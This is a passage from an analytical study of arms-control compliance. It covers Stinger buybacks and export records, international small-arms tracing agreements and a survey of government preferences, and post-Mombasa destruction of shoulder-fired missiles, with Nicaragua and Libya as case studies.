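### The Stingers that Washington sold

Coll writes that the CIA recorded the serial numbers of the Stingers it handed out and kept a fairly close count of them until they crossed into Afghanistan. The Pentagon kept worse records of the Stingers it sold openly to other governments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the evidence in May 2004 in *Further Improvements Needed in U.S. Efforts to Counter Threats*.

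Army data showed 7,551 Stingers exported since 1982, while the database of the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales showed 8,331. The difference of 780 was more than the number of missiles the CIA thought were loose in Afghanistan in 1996. Egypt had received 89 Stingers according to one list and none according to the other. In one country, American inspectors found about 30 per cent more Stingers than the Army had on record, and in another the recorded total was 156 lower than the Army's. Staff had lost or misfiled paper shipping records, and had probably destroyed others during drives to cut paperwork. In Japan, the only records available in 2003 were the Japanese government's.

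The mismatches meant that inspectors had no reliable list to compare with the shelves, so they might not have known if a missile was missing. They do not prove that anyone stole one. Inspection methods also varied. One American team had opened the cases to read the numbers on the missiles, but had checked only about a quarter of the country's stock. Another had counted every case but opened none, so it would have missed an empty one.

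Pentagon rules required officials to inspect every exported Stinger each year until 1998, when the Pentagon cut the requirement to 5 per cent, reasoning that the buyers were already counting their own missiles twice a year. In June 2003, seven months after the Mombasa attack, it restored the requirement to 100 per cent. The auditors reported no change in the buyers' own counts, but the Pentagon had become more afraid of an attack, so the decision closely fits the self-protection motive.

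### The buyer's motives and the sellers'

The American side of the buyback also fits that motive. The United States had otherwise lost interest in Afghanistan, but it spent money there to recover the weapon that could bring down its aircraft. Coll reckons that the cash paid for Stingers in the mid-1990s rivalled all the humanitarian aid the rest of the US government gave Afghanistan in those years. Much of the cash went to warlords who were wrecking the country's towns, so concern for Afghan civilians can hardly explain the programme. Reputation is also a weaker explanation, since a secret programme earns no credit abroad, although officials surely feared the scandal of an American missile destroying an American airliner.

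The price was also reasonable for a government with that fear. If losing an airliner costs $500 million, as in the earlier illustration of the decision rule, $65 million is worth paying to lower the total chance of such a loss by at least 13 percentage points. Nobody can know whether the buyback did so, because that depends on who would have bought the missiles otherwise.

The sellers' behavior is much weaker evidence about states. Most were commanders with no treaty obligations and no export licence to lose, and one who sold a missile to the CIA for $100,000 might have sold it to Iran for $110,000. Money explains their sales well enough, but they could sell each missile only once and had no continuing duty that anyone could check. A government that accepts money to destroy its missiles, as several did after Mombasa, still has to guard the ones it keeps.

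Massoud came closest to being a state seller. In September 1996, when he was defence minister of a failing government, a CIA officer, Gary Schroen, flew to Kabul and asked him to sell his eight Stingers and help collect others in the north. Massoud agreed. The money was welcome, but his advisers wanted supplies, political support and a public American stand against the Taliban, and thought the missile deal a poor substitute. That looks more like the access motive than the payment motive, though Washington was offering very little access. Within a week of Schroen's departure, the Taliban had driven Massoud out of the capital.

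## 1995 to 2026: tracing small arms, and who wanted it

Rifles and pistols were too numerous for any government to buy back, as the United States could hope to do with a few hundred stray Stingers. *Toward Internationally Regulated Goods* (Efrat 2010) cites estimates that at least 875 million small arms were in circulation, three quarters of them owned by civilians. Outside wars, they killed at least 200,000 people a year, counting suicides and accidents. Governments whose people were dying asked for better ways to trace the weapons because they wanted to know who had allowed them to be diverted.

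### How a trace works and where it breaks

Suppose police seize a rifle from a robber. Its marks normally give the maker, the country and year of manufacture, the calibre and a serial number. The police send these details to the country of manufacture, where someone looks up the serial number and finds that the factory sold the rifle to, say, a neighbouring army in 2009. The police then ask that army's government what happened to it. The government may answer that it sold the rifle to a dealer or that raiders took it from a barracks. If it insists that the rifle is still in store, somebody has missed the loss or is hiding it.

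The trace ends at the last lawful holder on record. It shows roughly where and when the rifle was diverted, whereas location checks on AI chips aim to show where a chip is now. An import mark shortens the trace. If the neighbouring army had stamped its country's name and the year of import on the rifle, the police could have started with that country.

*The International Tracing Instrument* (2018), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gives the conclusions of experts who met in Geneva that February to discuss why traces fail. Officers often misidentify the weapon, and a serial number is of little use without the right make. Some weapons have no marks because criminals filed them off or village gunsmiths never added them. Newer rifles have parts that owners can swap, so one gun may carry several numbers.

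The next obstacle is often that guns outlast their records. A state that keeps export files for only ten years, the minimum under the Arms Trade Treaty, cannot trace a rifle it sold in 2009 if police find it today.

Some failures were more mundane. One expert described officers who photographed a foreign weapon and then didn't know whom to contact. Another came from a country whose rules required police to take every illicit weapon to the capital, but the police had no way to transport them. A reply about a single gun could take months.

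These problems compound. In an invented example, a trace needs five things: the police identify the gun, its marks are legible, the maker has the record, the importing state has its own, and both governments reply. If each happens four times in five, the trace succeeds only about one time in three. Fixing one step helps less than a government might expect, because the others can still fail.

Cartridges are harder to trace than guns. Factories make them by the million, and one production lot may go to several buyers, so investigators who find a loose cartridge at a crime scene may learn who made it but not who bought it. Makers can print a bar code on the packaging with the lot and the purchaser's name, but the experts said that few countries require this.

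### Three agreements, two of them voluntary

In November 1997 the Organization of American States adopted a legally binding convention against the illicit manufacture and trafficking of firearms, ammunition and explosives. It sets common standards for marking, record-keeping and tracing. Gun crime gave Latin American states a strong motive. In 2002, Colombia had about 52 gun murders per 100,000 people, compared with 0.35 in Norway. Mexico had pressed for the convention because its criminals were getting guns from the United States. The United States signed the convention but has not ratified it.

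The UN began its own work on small arms in 1995, and civil war mattered at least as much as crime in that work. A Kenyan official told Efrat that the weapon of mass destruction in his country was the Kalashnikov. A Somali official explained that his government was too poor, and its territory too large, to disarm the militias, so it needed other countries to stop supplying them.

In July 2001 a UN conference adopted the Programme of Action on small arms. The Programme asked governments to name contact points, criminalise illicit manufacture and report regularly, according to a summary by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. It is a political declaration, and a Tanzanian official said it "does not force anyone to do anything". It has no inspectors, and governments report on themselves. It does not forbid sales to unauthorised armed groups or explicitly mention ammunition.

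The Programme also called for a study of whether an agreement on tracing was feasible. Experts appointed by governments reported in 2003 that it was, and in 2005 governments agreed on the International Tracing Instrument. They promised to mark every weapon at manufacture and, where possible, at import, and to keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and other records for at least 20. They also promised to cooperate with trace requests. The marks had to be "conspicuous without technical aids or tools" (Scoop, *Illicit Weapons Report Gives Guidelines On Tracing*, 2005).

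The International Tracing Instrument is also only a political commitment. It leaves out ammunition and lets governments withhold information for national security reasons. Small Arms Survey's *Connecting the Dots* (2006) called it a "modest, but significant" step forward. Campaigners were angrier. One reaction, published by the Global Policy Forum, mentions killings where nobody could prove how the killers got their ammunition, and blames "a tiny group of countries" for the outcome. The United States, Iran and Egypt had done the most to prevent a binding treaty.

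Efrat gives three reasons why a few reluctant governments got their way at the UN. Rules on arms exports are nearly useless unless the exporters take part, so exporters could set the terms. The conferences of 2001 and 2006 worked by consensus, which in effect gave every exporter a veto. And the governments that most wanted strict rules, mainly in Africa, had no rewards to offer or threats to make. The United States, by contrast, had tied drug control to economic and political support after the Second World War, and weaker countries accepted a strict treaty. A government selling rifles to Africa lost nothing by refusing a strict treaty on small arms, so B in the decision rule was close to zero.

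Another, simpler reason for omitting ammunition is that it is hard to trace. That cannot be the whole reason, because the United States insisted on keeping ammunition out of the entire UN process, including the parts unrelated to tracing. The 1997 convention and the UN's Firearms Protocol of May 2001, both binding, do cover trafficking in ammunition, but their marking rules apply only to guns. When Efrat wrote, neither the United States nor China had ratified the protocol.

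### Asking 118 governments what they wanted

Efrat wanted to know why some governments favoured strict rules and others did not. He interviewed officials from 118 countries in June and July 2006, during and just after a UN conference in New York that reviewed the Programme of Action. The officials came from foreign, defence, justice and interior ministries, police forces and armies. He usually spoke to one official per country, sent the questions in advance and promised not to name anyone.

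He scored each country's support for regulation from 0 to 5, based on whether it wanted the UN to deal with the legal arms trade or only the illicit one, whether it wanted legally binding commitments, and whether it wanted a stronger way to check compliance than voluntary reports. A country that wanted the weakest option on all three scored 0, and one that wanted the strongest scored 5.

Efrat then used an ordered logit to estimate how a country's characteristics affected its score. This model multiplies each characteristic by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability for each score. Efrat measured democracy from −10 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a complete democracy. Each point adds 0.138 to the total, so going from one end to the other adds 2.76, which multiplies the odds of scoring 5 by about 16. A complete autocracy that is average in other respects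 has a 0.11 probability of scoring 5, or odds of about 1 to 8. Multiplying those odds by 16 gives about 2 to 1, close to the 0.63 probability that Efrat reports for a complete democracy.

The table gives his estimates for each characteristic, with the others held at their averages.

| Change in the country | Change in the probability of scoring 5 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From complete autocracy to complete democracy | +0.52 | +0.32 to +0.68 |
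| From Switzerland's income per person to Mali's | +0.45 | +0.12 to +0.70 |
| From no humanitarian aid to Norway's level | +0.41 | +0.04 to +0.63 |
| From France's homicide rate to Brazil's | +0.36 | +0.06 to +0.61 |
| From no refugees to as many as fled Liberia | +0.26 | −0.01 to +0.48 |
| From no state-owned arms exporter to having one | −0.29 | −0.45 to −0.09 |
| From another legal tradition to common law | −0.23 | −0.40 to −0.05 |

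Efrat expected each of these effects. Governments of countries with many murders want other countries to control their exports, and so do poor governments that cannot police their own borders. Autocracies rely on guns to stay in power and fear losing their supply. A Syrian official, for example, thought other states would use export rules to deny his country arms because of its ties to Iran and Palestinian groups. A government that owns an arms factory loses money when sales fall. Countries with common-law systems tend to be more cautious about treaties.

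The figure for humanitarian aid is better evidence of a humanitarian motive than anything in the history of CoCom or the Stingers. Norway and Sweden had little to fear from African militias, and a British official said his government's main motive was moral. But the confidence interval starts at 0.04, so the effect may be tiny. The measure is also indirect. It is the share of a country's bilateral aid that is humanitarian, and it may partly reflect other traits generous European governments have in common.

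It is unclear whether murders at home or concern for foreigners mattered more, because the intervals for the two estimates overlap almost completely. The homicide estimate also comes from a smaller sample of 94 countries. In that sample, the weight on national income falls by more than half and is no longer distinguishable from zero, so poor countries may have wanted rules partly because they had more murders.

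Efrat also asked a question closer to tracing: whether each country would support a mechanism for making small arms transfers transparent, such as adding them to the UN's register of arms sales. Having a state-owned exporter cut the odds of greater support to less than a tenth of what they would otherwise have been. On the 0 to 5 scale, it cut them only to between a quarter and two fifths. Neither homicides nor refugees had a clear effect on the answers about transparency. Governments that sold weapons themselves seem to have disliked disclosure even more than regulation.

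Some governments had conflicting motives. The United States scored 1. Stricter controls might have protected its soldiers abroad, but it wanted to remain free to arm rebel groups, and the National Rifle Association, the main lobby for American gun owners, saw the UN process as a threat. India, which had a terrorism problem but also a state-owned arms industry, scored 2. Austria scored 5 even though its private arms makers had objected.

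### Why support is not conduct

An official who asks for binding rules on arms exports is usually asking other countries to change. Somalia scored 5 but exported no arms, so the rules would have required little of it. Austria's 5 is stronger evidence of support, because its firms stood to lose sales. But Austria was only stating a preference in an interview, about a treaty nobody expected to pass that summer.

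Efrat checked the answers against ratification of the Firearms Protocol and found a correlation of only 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match. Speaking to a single official is another weakness, because ministries disagree and the diplomat who supports tracing in New York may not work with the police who would have to do it. The promise of anonymity makes it less likely that officials were trying to look good, but they may still have been repeating an official line.

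In the autumn of 2005, weeks before the tracing commitments took effect, many governments had not yet worked out how to bring their laws and practices into line with them, according to the Small Arms Survey (2006).

*Implementing the Programme of Action and International Tracing Instrument* (Holtom and Ben Hamo Yeger, 2018) analysed reports that 110 states sent to the UN between 2012 and 2017. Eighty-three states said they had procedures for tracing small arms, and 74 named the agency that sends tracing requests. Sixty-nine reported cooperating with the international police organisation INTERPOL, but none said how.

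Nobody verifies these reports, and the UN's reporting form had no question about how many tracing requests a state had sent or answered. The number of questions on tracing fell from 17 in the 2011 version to nine in the 2014 version. A 2018 revision included a question about how many seized weapons had led to a trace request, but none about whether anyone had found out where the weapons came from.

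Import marking shows how far reports and practice may differ. An earlier analysis found that fewer than 10 per cent of reporting states said in 2012 that they ensured imported arms were marked. In Holtom and Ben Hamo Yeger's sample, 78 of 110 states said they required import marks. Yet the experts who met in Geneva in 2018 stressed that most states did not mark imports. All three statements could be true, since 78 is well under half of the UN's 193 members, and a state can require marks that nobody applies. Namibia reported with unusual frankness that it had received a marking machine from the United States but had not started on the army's guns, and that software problems were slowing work on the police's guns.

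Namibia had reason to want the marks and had accepted the machine, but it lacked the skill or support to use the machine. Forty of the 110 states asked for help with record-keeping in their latest reports, and 37 asked for help with tracing procedures, most of them in Africa and the Americas. Governments in these regions also told Efrat that they wanted strict rules, so they had a self-interested reason to trace guns but lacked the means.

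### Traces that solve the requester's crimes

Tracing is easier to observe in the United States, where police rely on it. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) runs eTrace, an online system where American and many foreign police forces submit details of recovered guns. Federal law forbids a central register of gun owners, so ATF staff contact the maker, then the wholesaler, then the shop, whose paperwork names the first retail buyer. If that buyer later sold the gun privately, the trace usually ends there.

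The crime motive explains well why the United States does this much work without a binding treaty on tracing. American detectives need trace results for their own cases. Requests from abroad are useful too, because a gun that turns up in Mexico may lead ATF to someone in Texas who is buying for smugglers. The burden falls on a few shops and buyers rather than on the government.

The United States will trace guns for foreign police, but since 2003 Congress has barred ATF from releasing most trace data to anyone except police and prosecutors. This makes it hard for journalists, or for people suing the gun trade, to find out which shops sell the most guns later found at crime scenes.

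Elsewhere the results are weaker. In 14 states that gave figures to the UN, authorities established the illicit origin or context of 28 per cent of the weapons they had seized, found or received, according to Giezendanner and colleagues. States that can supply such figures probably trace better than most, so the worldwide share may well be lower. Police may never have requested a trace, so a low share doesn't mean that governments refused to answer. Some forces don't try to trace guns more than 20 years old, and others see no point in tracing a gun when it is unlikely to lead to a prosecution.

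Records may also go unused. Giezendanner and colleagues found that 105 states say they keep records of arms transfers for at least ten years, 55 of them indefinitely, but the reports don't show whether anyone consults them. Keeping records takes little effort and gives a government something to report, while searching them takes staff time and may reveal something embarrassing.

### Traces that embarrass the supplier

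Conflict Armament Research records weapons in war zones and asks suppliers questions they have less reason to answer. Its field teams photograph a captured rifle where they find it and write down its marks. They then send the maker a request with the photographs and an account of the circumstances, and allow 28 days for a reply, as a staff member explained in WTTL's *Industry Cooperation in Arms Supply Tracing*. If the maker names a buyer, the investigators can ask that buyer what it did with the rifle.

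Conflict Armament Research's *A Case For Tracing* reports that the organisation sent 3,087 such requests to governments, manufacturers, brokers and others between 2015 and 2019, and received 1,238 formal responses, or 40 per cent. Governments received 1,933 of the requests. Response rates varied widely by region, and seven European states answered more than 95 per cent of the time. The 40 per cent measures only how often recipients replied, and some replies limited an investigation instead of helping it. The 28 per cent above measures the share of weapons whose origin authorities established, so the two figures can't be compared.

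A response rate of forty per cent is arguably quite high, since no government owes a private organisation an answer and some countries' laws forbid one. The European Union and the United States fund the organisation, which may encourage European governments to reply, and the countries that almost always answer are also likely to have good records and enough staff. Their answers are real compliance in one sense, since looking up old sales takes work that no treaty requires. But answering may also do them little harm, because a supplier that sold rifles lawfully, after the buyer promised in writing to keep them, can use the trace to show that the buyer broke the promise.

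The supplier's position is very different if it made the delivery in secret, or sold to a government it knew would pass the rifles on. The experts in Geneva called the sensitivity of tracing data one of the main obstacles to the International Tracing Instrument. Traces often reveal deliveries into conflict areas, or weapons that went missing from a state's stores, and some governments do not want to disclose either. The experts said this could block cooperation even where a state had a good tracing system. The national security exemption gives such governments a lawful reason to refuse.

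Another advantage of police requests over requests from war zones is that governments can return the favour. A police force that answers a neighbour's request today may need the neighbour's help next month. A government fighting a civil war has little to offer an arms exporter in exchange, and often doesn't trace captured weapons itself. The exporter's main benefit is a warning that its weapons are being diverted, which is useful only if it wants to stop the diversion. Some exporters do, and the experts reported that traces from conflicts had led to tighter export rules and the prosecution of brokers.

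Embarrassment can keep a government from answering a trace request, but it can also push one to answer, which is why some of the experts suggested naming and shaming governments that ignore requests. A state that cares about its reputation may then find silence more damaging than an answer. But silence is a weak sign of guilt. A government may fail to reply because the sale was secret, because its contact person has changed jobs, or because nobody can find the file. Stronger evidence would be the same government answering promptly about ordinary sales but not about politically awkward ones, since that would rule out a shortage of staff.

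## 2002 to 2023: destroying missiles after the Mombasa attack

Many governments that had refused a binding treaty on rifles soon accepted much stricter rules for shoulder-fired missiles, though these were also voluntary. They changed their minds because of an attack on 28 November 2002, when al-Qaeda terrorists fired two SA-7 missiles at an Israeli airliner taking off from Mombasa, Kenya, with 271 people on board. Both missiles missed, probably because the attackers used them badly, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countering the MANPADS Threat*.

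Rebels had been shooting down civilian aircraft with shoulder-fired missiles since 1978. By 2003 such missiles had hit more than 40, causing about 25 crashes and over 600 deaths, according to the U.S. State Department's *The MANPADS Menace* (2005). Nearly all the attacks took place in war zones, such as Rhodesia and Angola, and Schroeder describes international cooperation in those years as fitful and piecemeal. Washington had a government-wide strategy within weeks of the Mombasa attack. Fear that a Western airliner would be next explains this timing better than concern for the victims, because the strategy followed a near miss rather than any of the earlier attacks that killed people.

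### What governments promised

Diplomats already had export standards to build on. After a TWA airliner crashed off New York in 1996, some people suspected a missile (investigators later blamed a fuel tank), and the State Department began negotiating the standards. In December 2000 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of exporting states that had replaced CoCom, adopted a first version of them.

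In June 2003 the G8, a group of seven large industrial democracies and Russia, agreed to an American plan at their summit in Evian. They promised to help other countries destroy surplus missiles, to sell only to governments or their authorised agents, and to exchange information about uncooperative countries. They also promised to study launch controls for new missiles. One proposal, still only an idea in 2007, was a device that would disable a missile unless its owner kept entering a valid code, so that a stolen one would soon be useless.

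The Wassenaar members tightened their rules that December. An exporting government now had to approve each sale separately and could not use private brokers. It also had to be satisfied that the buyer would count the missiles every month, guard the storage site around the clock, let nobody in alone, and keep the missiles separate from their firing mechanisms. Regional organisations in Europe, the Asia-Pacific and the Americas had adopted similar rules by June 2005, bringing the number of participating countries to more than 95.

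The ban on supplying armed groups is the best evidence that states made these agreements to protect themselves. In the UN talks on small arms, the United States had insisted on remaining free to arm rebels. It kept that freedom for rifles but gave it up for shoulder-fired missiles, the one infantry weapon that could easily bring down its airliners.

None of these bodies can inspect a depot or punish a member, and diplomats are reluctant to embarrass one another. In 2004 the GAO concluded that Washington had "little assurance" that the promises would change what other governments did. Iran, North Korea and Pakistan make such missiles but belonged to none of the groups that adopted the rules. UN investigators later accused Iran of sending dozens of missiles to an Islamist movement in Somalia.

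Russia had its own reason to cooperate, because rebels in Chechnya had taken Russian missiles from unguarded warehouses and bought others cheaply from Russian soldiers. On 24 February 2005, in Bratislava, US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Russian Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov signed an arrangement to destroy obsolete missiles, improve security at depots and tell each other about sales to third countries. Around that time Russia also began including a right of inspection in its contracts for Igla missiles, although the Wassenaar rules did not require one.

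Neither the Wassenaar rules nor the Bratislava arrangement stopped Russia from selling to friendly governments. Venezuela acquired about 5,000 advanced Iglas under President Hugo Chávez, the largest known stock in Latin America. If the Venezuelan state collapsed, those missiles would be far more dangerous to airliners than the old ones Russia had agreed to destroy.

### One airliner against one missile

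RAND, an American research institute, estimated in 2005 what it would cost the US economy if terrorists shot down one airliner. The Arms Control Association's *MANPADS at a Glance* lists the main parts: nearly $1 billion in direct costs, more than $3 billion if airports closed for a week, and up to $12 billion if people then avoided flying for months. The total is over $16 billion, about thirty times the $500 million invented for the earlier illustrations of the decision rule.

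Most of that loss depends on how the government and passengers react. According to the Cato Institute, RAND's estimates ranged from $1.4 billion, if airports closed for a single day, to $70.7 billion.

Destroying a missile is cheap by comparison. The United States paid about $300,000 to destroy 1,000 missiles in Nicaragua, or $300 each, as the arms researchers behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Nicaragua Agrees to Destroy More MANPADS* reported. That expense pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a shoot-down by more than $300 divided by the loss:

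| Loss from one shoot-down | Smallest drop in the chance that justifies $300 |
|---|---|
| $1.4 billion | 1 in 4.7 million |
| $16 billion | 1 in 53 million |
| $70.7 billion | 1 in 236 million |

A rough calculation suggests that an ordinary missile comes close to the middle figure. Factories had made about a million of them, and about 25 civilian aircraft had crashed after being hit, or one for every 40,000 missiles. None was an American airliner. If one in a thousand such crashes in future involved an American airliner, each missile would have a 1 in 40 million chance of bringing one down, slightly more than the 1 in 53 million needed.

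A poorly guarded missile is more dangerous than an average one, so the true chance of an attack was probably higher for the missiles that Washington targeted. But terrorists who cannot get one missile may find another, so destroying it does not remove the whole risk. An attack abroad might also leave American airports open, which would make the loss much smaller.

Destroying missiles cost far less than equipping airliners to defend against them would have. RAND estimated that developing anti-missile systems, fitting them to airliners and running them would cost about $40 billion over 20 years, or $2 billion a year, according to CNN Money (2005). The State Department's programme for destroying small arms and missiles had cost less than $50 million in its first five years, so even a government that cared only about its own passengers would want to pay for it.

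Few of those billions would come out of Nicaragua's economy, so H in the decision rule was small for Nicaragua, while destroying its missiles meant giving up most of its air defence. Washington therefore had to pay for the destruction, and some countries that owned missiles wanted more than that.

### Counting the destroyed missiles

The State Department has published running totals since 2005, but it has changed what it counts:

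| Date | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Over 17,000 | Shoulder-fired missiles, about 13,000 of them since 2003 |
| January 2008 | Over 24,000 | Shoulder-fired missiles in 22 countries since 2003 |
| 2011 | More than 32,500 | Shoulder-fired missiles |
| April 2021 | Nearly 41,000 | Shoulder-fired and anti-tank missiles |
| Fiscal year 2023 | More than 43,000 | Shoulder-fired and anti-tank missiles |

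The 2008 figure comes from the U.S. State Department's *United States Efforts to Protect International Aviation from Man-Portable Air Defense Systems* (2008). Schroeder's higher figure of 29,000, from early 2007, included 8,000 missiles that governments had only promised to destroy. The State Department dates its fiscal 2023 total from 2006, when a White House directive set up a task force on these missiles. That total probably continues the earlier count with a different starting date, since a new count begun in 2006 would have had to grow much faster.

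The later totals overstate progress against missiles that threaten airliners because they include anti-tank missiles, which are dangerous to vehicles and buildings but poor weapons against an airliner. The published figures do not separate them from anti-aircraft missiles. Even with anti-tank missiles included, growth in the count slowed from about 2,600 missiles a year between 2005 and 2011 to about 850 a year over the next decade. Governments willing to give up their missiles had probably done so early, and donors may also have felt less urgency as years passed without an attack on an American airliner.

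It is much harder to say how many of these missiles terrorists might have obtained. In 2004 American intelligence agencies estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 missiles were outside any government's control, about 1 per cent of the 500,000 to 750,000 in the world. Tens of thousands more were in government stores with doubtful security. Destruction programmes draw almost entirely on government stores, so they cannot reach most of the missiles already outside government control.

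Some of those stores were certainly unsafe. American teams found missiles lying in dirt where schoolchildren played, and in Liberia they found four in a shed that one official described as "guarded only by a chicken with no tail feathers". But nearly 6,000 of the first 17,000 came from Bosnia's government stockpile, and the public figures don't show how well Bosnia had guarded them. If 1% of the 43,000 would otherwise have leaked, a rate invented for illustration, the programme kept 430 missiles off the black market.

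Most of the destroyed missiles were also old, first-generation models, which suggests that governments gave up what they no longer wanted. Downs and colleagues raised the same objection to treaties with good compliance records. The objection has less force here, because an old missile that is useless against a modern fighter can still hit a slow airliner. The missiles at Mombasa were 24 years old. An owner could therefore give up very little and still remove a real danger to other people, if the missiles worked.

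### Nicaragua's surplus and Honduras's jets

In the 1980s the Soviet Union gave Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government about 2,000 SA-7s to use against the contras, rebels backed by the United States. In 1990 Sandinista officers sold 28 of them to rebels in El Salvador, and three years later 19 more turned up in the ruins of a repair shop in Managua after an arms cache there exploded.

In 2001 the Nicaraguan army sold 3,000 rifles to a dealer who claimed to be buying for the Panamanian police. He sent them to a Colombian paramilitary group. Investigators from the Organization of American States concluded that one telephone call to Panama would have prevented the diversion.

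After a visit from US Secretary of State Colin Powell in late 2003, President Enrique Bolaños, a conservative, agreed to reduce the stockpile. The army destroyed 333 missiles in May 2004 and about 670 more by the end of November. This was a real change in conduct, since destroyed missiles cannot be restored if policy changes. Relations between the two armies were also improving. American military aid had resumed in 2003 after a break of 24 years, and in August 2004 Nicaragua's army chief met his American counterpart at the Pentagon.

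In November 2004 Bolaños promised the visiting US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that Nicaragua would destroy every missile within 18 months and said it wanted no compensation, according to the Taipei Times (2004). But the army wanted to keep about 400 because of Honduras, which had F-5 jets and the largest air force in Central America, while Nicaragua had no combat planes. The Tico Times' *Missile Destruction Raises Security Debate* (2004) reported that Honduras had refused to cut its fleet. The two countries had also been disputing their sea border since 1999.

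Within weeks of that promise, Nicaragua's National Assembly took the decision away from Bolaños. A new arms law required 56 of its 90 members to approve any further destruction, which was impossible without votes from the Sandinistas, who held 38 seats. The Liberals, the largest other party, had supported destruction but voted for the law anyway. The Nicaraguan journalist Grigsby reports in *Hawks, Missiles, Pressure, Reasons and Resistance* that they hoped to win the release of their leader, Arnoldo Alemán, a former president convicted of fraud, in exchange.

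Grigsby, who plainly sympathizes with the army, also explains why its officers distrusted the request. Several of the American officials pressing Nicaragua to destroy its missiles had helped run the contra war, and Washington was not asking Peru, Ecuador or Colombia to give up similar missiles. The officers thought Washington wanted to humiliate an army with Sandinista roots. The record of leaks did support Washington's case, and in January 2005 Nicaraguan police seized an SA-7 that two men were trying to sell. Army sources told Grigsby that the contras had captured that missile in battle in the 1980s, which would mean it had not come from a depot.

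The Assembly now asked for $80 million to destroy the remaining 1,051 missiles, or about $76,000 each. Nicaragua had earlier suggested trading them for American aircraft and radar worth the same total. The demand may therefore have been partly a request for replacement air defence, although the politicians surely wanted the money too.

Washington refused. If losing an airliner would cost $16 billion, as RAND estimated, $76,000 per missile was worth paying only if each missile had more than a 1 in 210,000 chance of bringing down an American airliner. Other owners would also have heard about the price. Paying that much for the 17,000 missiles already destroyed by September 2005 would have cost about $1.3 billion.

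Instead, in March 2005 the United States froze about $2 million in military aid. Boese's *U.S. Urges Nicaraguan Arms Destruction* reported that the Sandinistas still would not agree without a wider deal on the region's armed forces. The frozen money paid for scholarships and training, not weapons, and the Nicaraguan defence analyst Roberto Cajina told The Tico Times that losing it had a "minimal" effect. The freeze failed because Nicaragua had so little US military aid to lose.

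In October the Pentagon restored the aid after Rumsfeld said he was satisfied that the remaining missiles were secure (U.S. Department of Defense, *Rumsfeld Satisfied Soviet Missiles Safe; Aid to Nicaragua Resumes*, 2005). Washington had also spent about $200,000 on better security for Nicaragua's arms depots. It had wanted Nicaragua to give up all its missiles but accepted keeping the rest under guard, which reduced the danger to airliners and let the army keep them for defence.

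The legislators also seemed to be relenting. They had lowered the threshold to a simple majority in March 2005, and the Federation of American Scientists reported that in July 2006 they voted to destroy 651 missiles. That vote can't have settled the matter, because the U.S. Embassy in Managua's *Scenesetter for Secdef Rumsfeld* (2006) shows that the embassy was still waiting for a vote in September. The embassy also expected Nicaragua to ask the United States to press Honduras to destroy the bomb racks of its F-5s. Bolaños needed such a concession to keep domestic support for destroying the missiles.

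Daniel Ortega, the Sandinista leader, returned to the presidency in January 2007. Within weeks he announced that Nicaragua should keep all its missiles because the United States was offering Honduras more aircraft. Honduras said the aircraft were small planes for spotting drug smugglers and illegal loggers, according to Reuters' *Nicaragua should keep Cold War missiles* (2007). Ortega replied that even without an upgrade, Honduras had an air force and Nicaragua did not.

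Later that year Ortega offered to destroy 651 missiles in exchange for helicopters and medical supplies, and the Pentagon sent hospital specialists to see what Nicaragua needed. AFP's *US offers Nicaragua health aid for missile destruction* (2008) reports that in July 2008 the American ambassador announced an offer of health aid for the destruction of 657 missiles. The deal would have left Nicaragua with about 400 missiles and needed only Ortega's signature.

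He had still not signed in March 2009, when his foreign minister told American diplomats that Nicaragua would accept their draft without further negotiation. Under that draft, Nicaragua would destroy 651 missiles in exchange for about $5 million of equipment and repairs at a children's hospital in Managua, according to the U.S. State Department cable *Assistant Secretary Shannon's March 2 Meeting* (2009). That was roughly $7,700 per missile, a tenth of what the Assembly had asked for. The Americans promised a quick reply. There seems to be no public record that anyone signed the agreement or that Nicaragua destroyed any more missiles, so it probably kept about 1,000.

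The timing of the foreign minister's visit suggests that he wanted more than a hospital. Nine days later, the board of an American aid agency was due to decide whether to continue a $175 million development programme in Nicaragua, which alleged fraud in local elections had put at risk. A 2010 cable from the U.S. Embassy in Managua, *Ortega and the U.S*, described Ortega's friendliness in early 2009 as a "charm offensive" meant to save that programme. It failed, and the United States cancelled part of the money. The cable does not mention the missiles, but a desire for access would explain why Ortega left the hospital offer unsigned for months, then accepted it in a hurry, and why nothing followed.

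The army wanted to keep about 400 missiles throughout. The aid freeze did not change that number, and Ortega returned to it after briefly demanding to keep them all. Those 400 were probably the missiles the army thought it needed against Honduras, and the other 650 a surplus that politicians would trade if offered enough. Schroeder doubted that any possible enemy had more than a handful of working attack aircraft, and Cajina thought some of the missiles might no longer work. Honduran jets still mattered, because Nicaragua had no other weapon to use against them and the United States was offering money but no replacement.

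American intelligence officers and some Bolivian officials took about 28 old missiles out of the country without the Bolivian government's approval. Evo Morales, elected president soon afterwards, promised to punish the officials and expel the American military advisers. The United States could hardly use this method often.

### Libya without a government

Muammar Gaddafi's Libya had a much larger stock of missiles than Nicaragua and a worse record. In the 1970s and 1980s it gave some to the Irish Republican Army and a Palestinian armed group. When rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, his depots were left unguarded, and there was no government that other states could pay for its missiles or pressure by threatening to cut aid. There was also no government to report stolen missiles, as the Wassenaar rules require of importing states.

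At the end of the war a multinational team found and destroyed about 5,000 of Gaddafi's missiles, five times as many as Nicaragua had destroyed. The team could destroy what it found because it had no parliament to persuade and no army insisting on a reserve. Most of the remaining missiles and components are still unaccounted for, according to the Arms Control Association, and investigators suspect that smugglers took some to Mali and Gaza.

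The looting of Iraq's depots after its government collapsed in 2003 had done similar damage. As many as 4,000 missiles went missing, about four times the number the United States removed from Nicaragua through years of diplomacy. American analysts tripled their estimate of the world's black-market stock to 6,000. Nicaragua's army at least guarded the 1,000 or so missiles it kept and let American officials visit its depots three times. Nobody could have asked the same of Libya in late 2011, and reducing its stock earlier would have required a deal with Gaddafi.

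## 1997 to 2026: foreign help with guarding and clearing arms depots

Albania's army depots emptied when the government lost control in 1997, as Libya's did later. Pyramid investment schemes had collapsed and wiped out many people's savings. Soldiers left their posts, and crowds took more than half a million guns, many of which later reached fighters in neighbouring Kosovo. Since then, richer countries have paid for better depots in states that still have a government they can work with.

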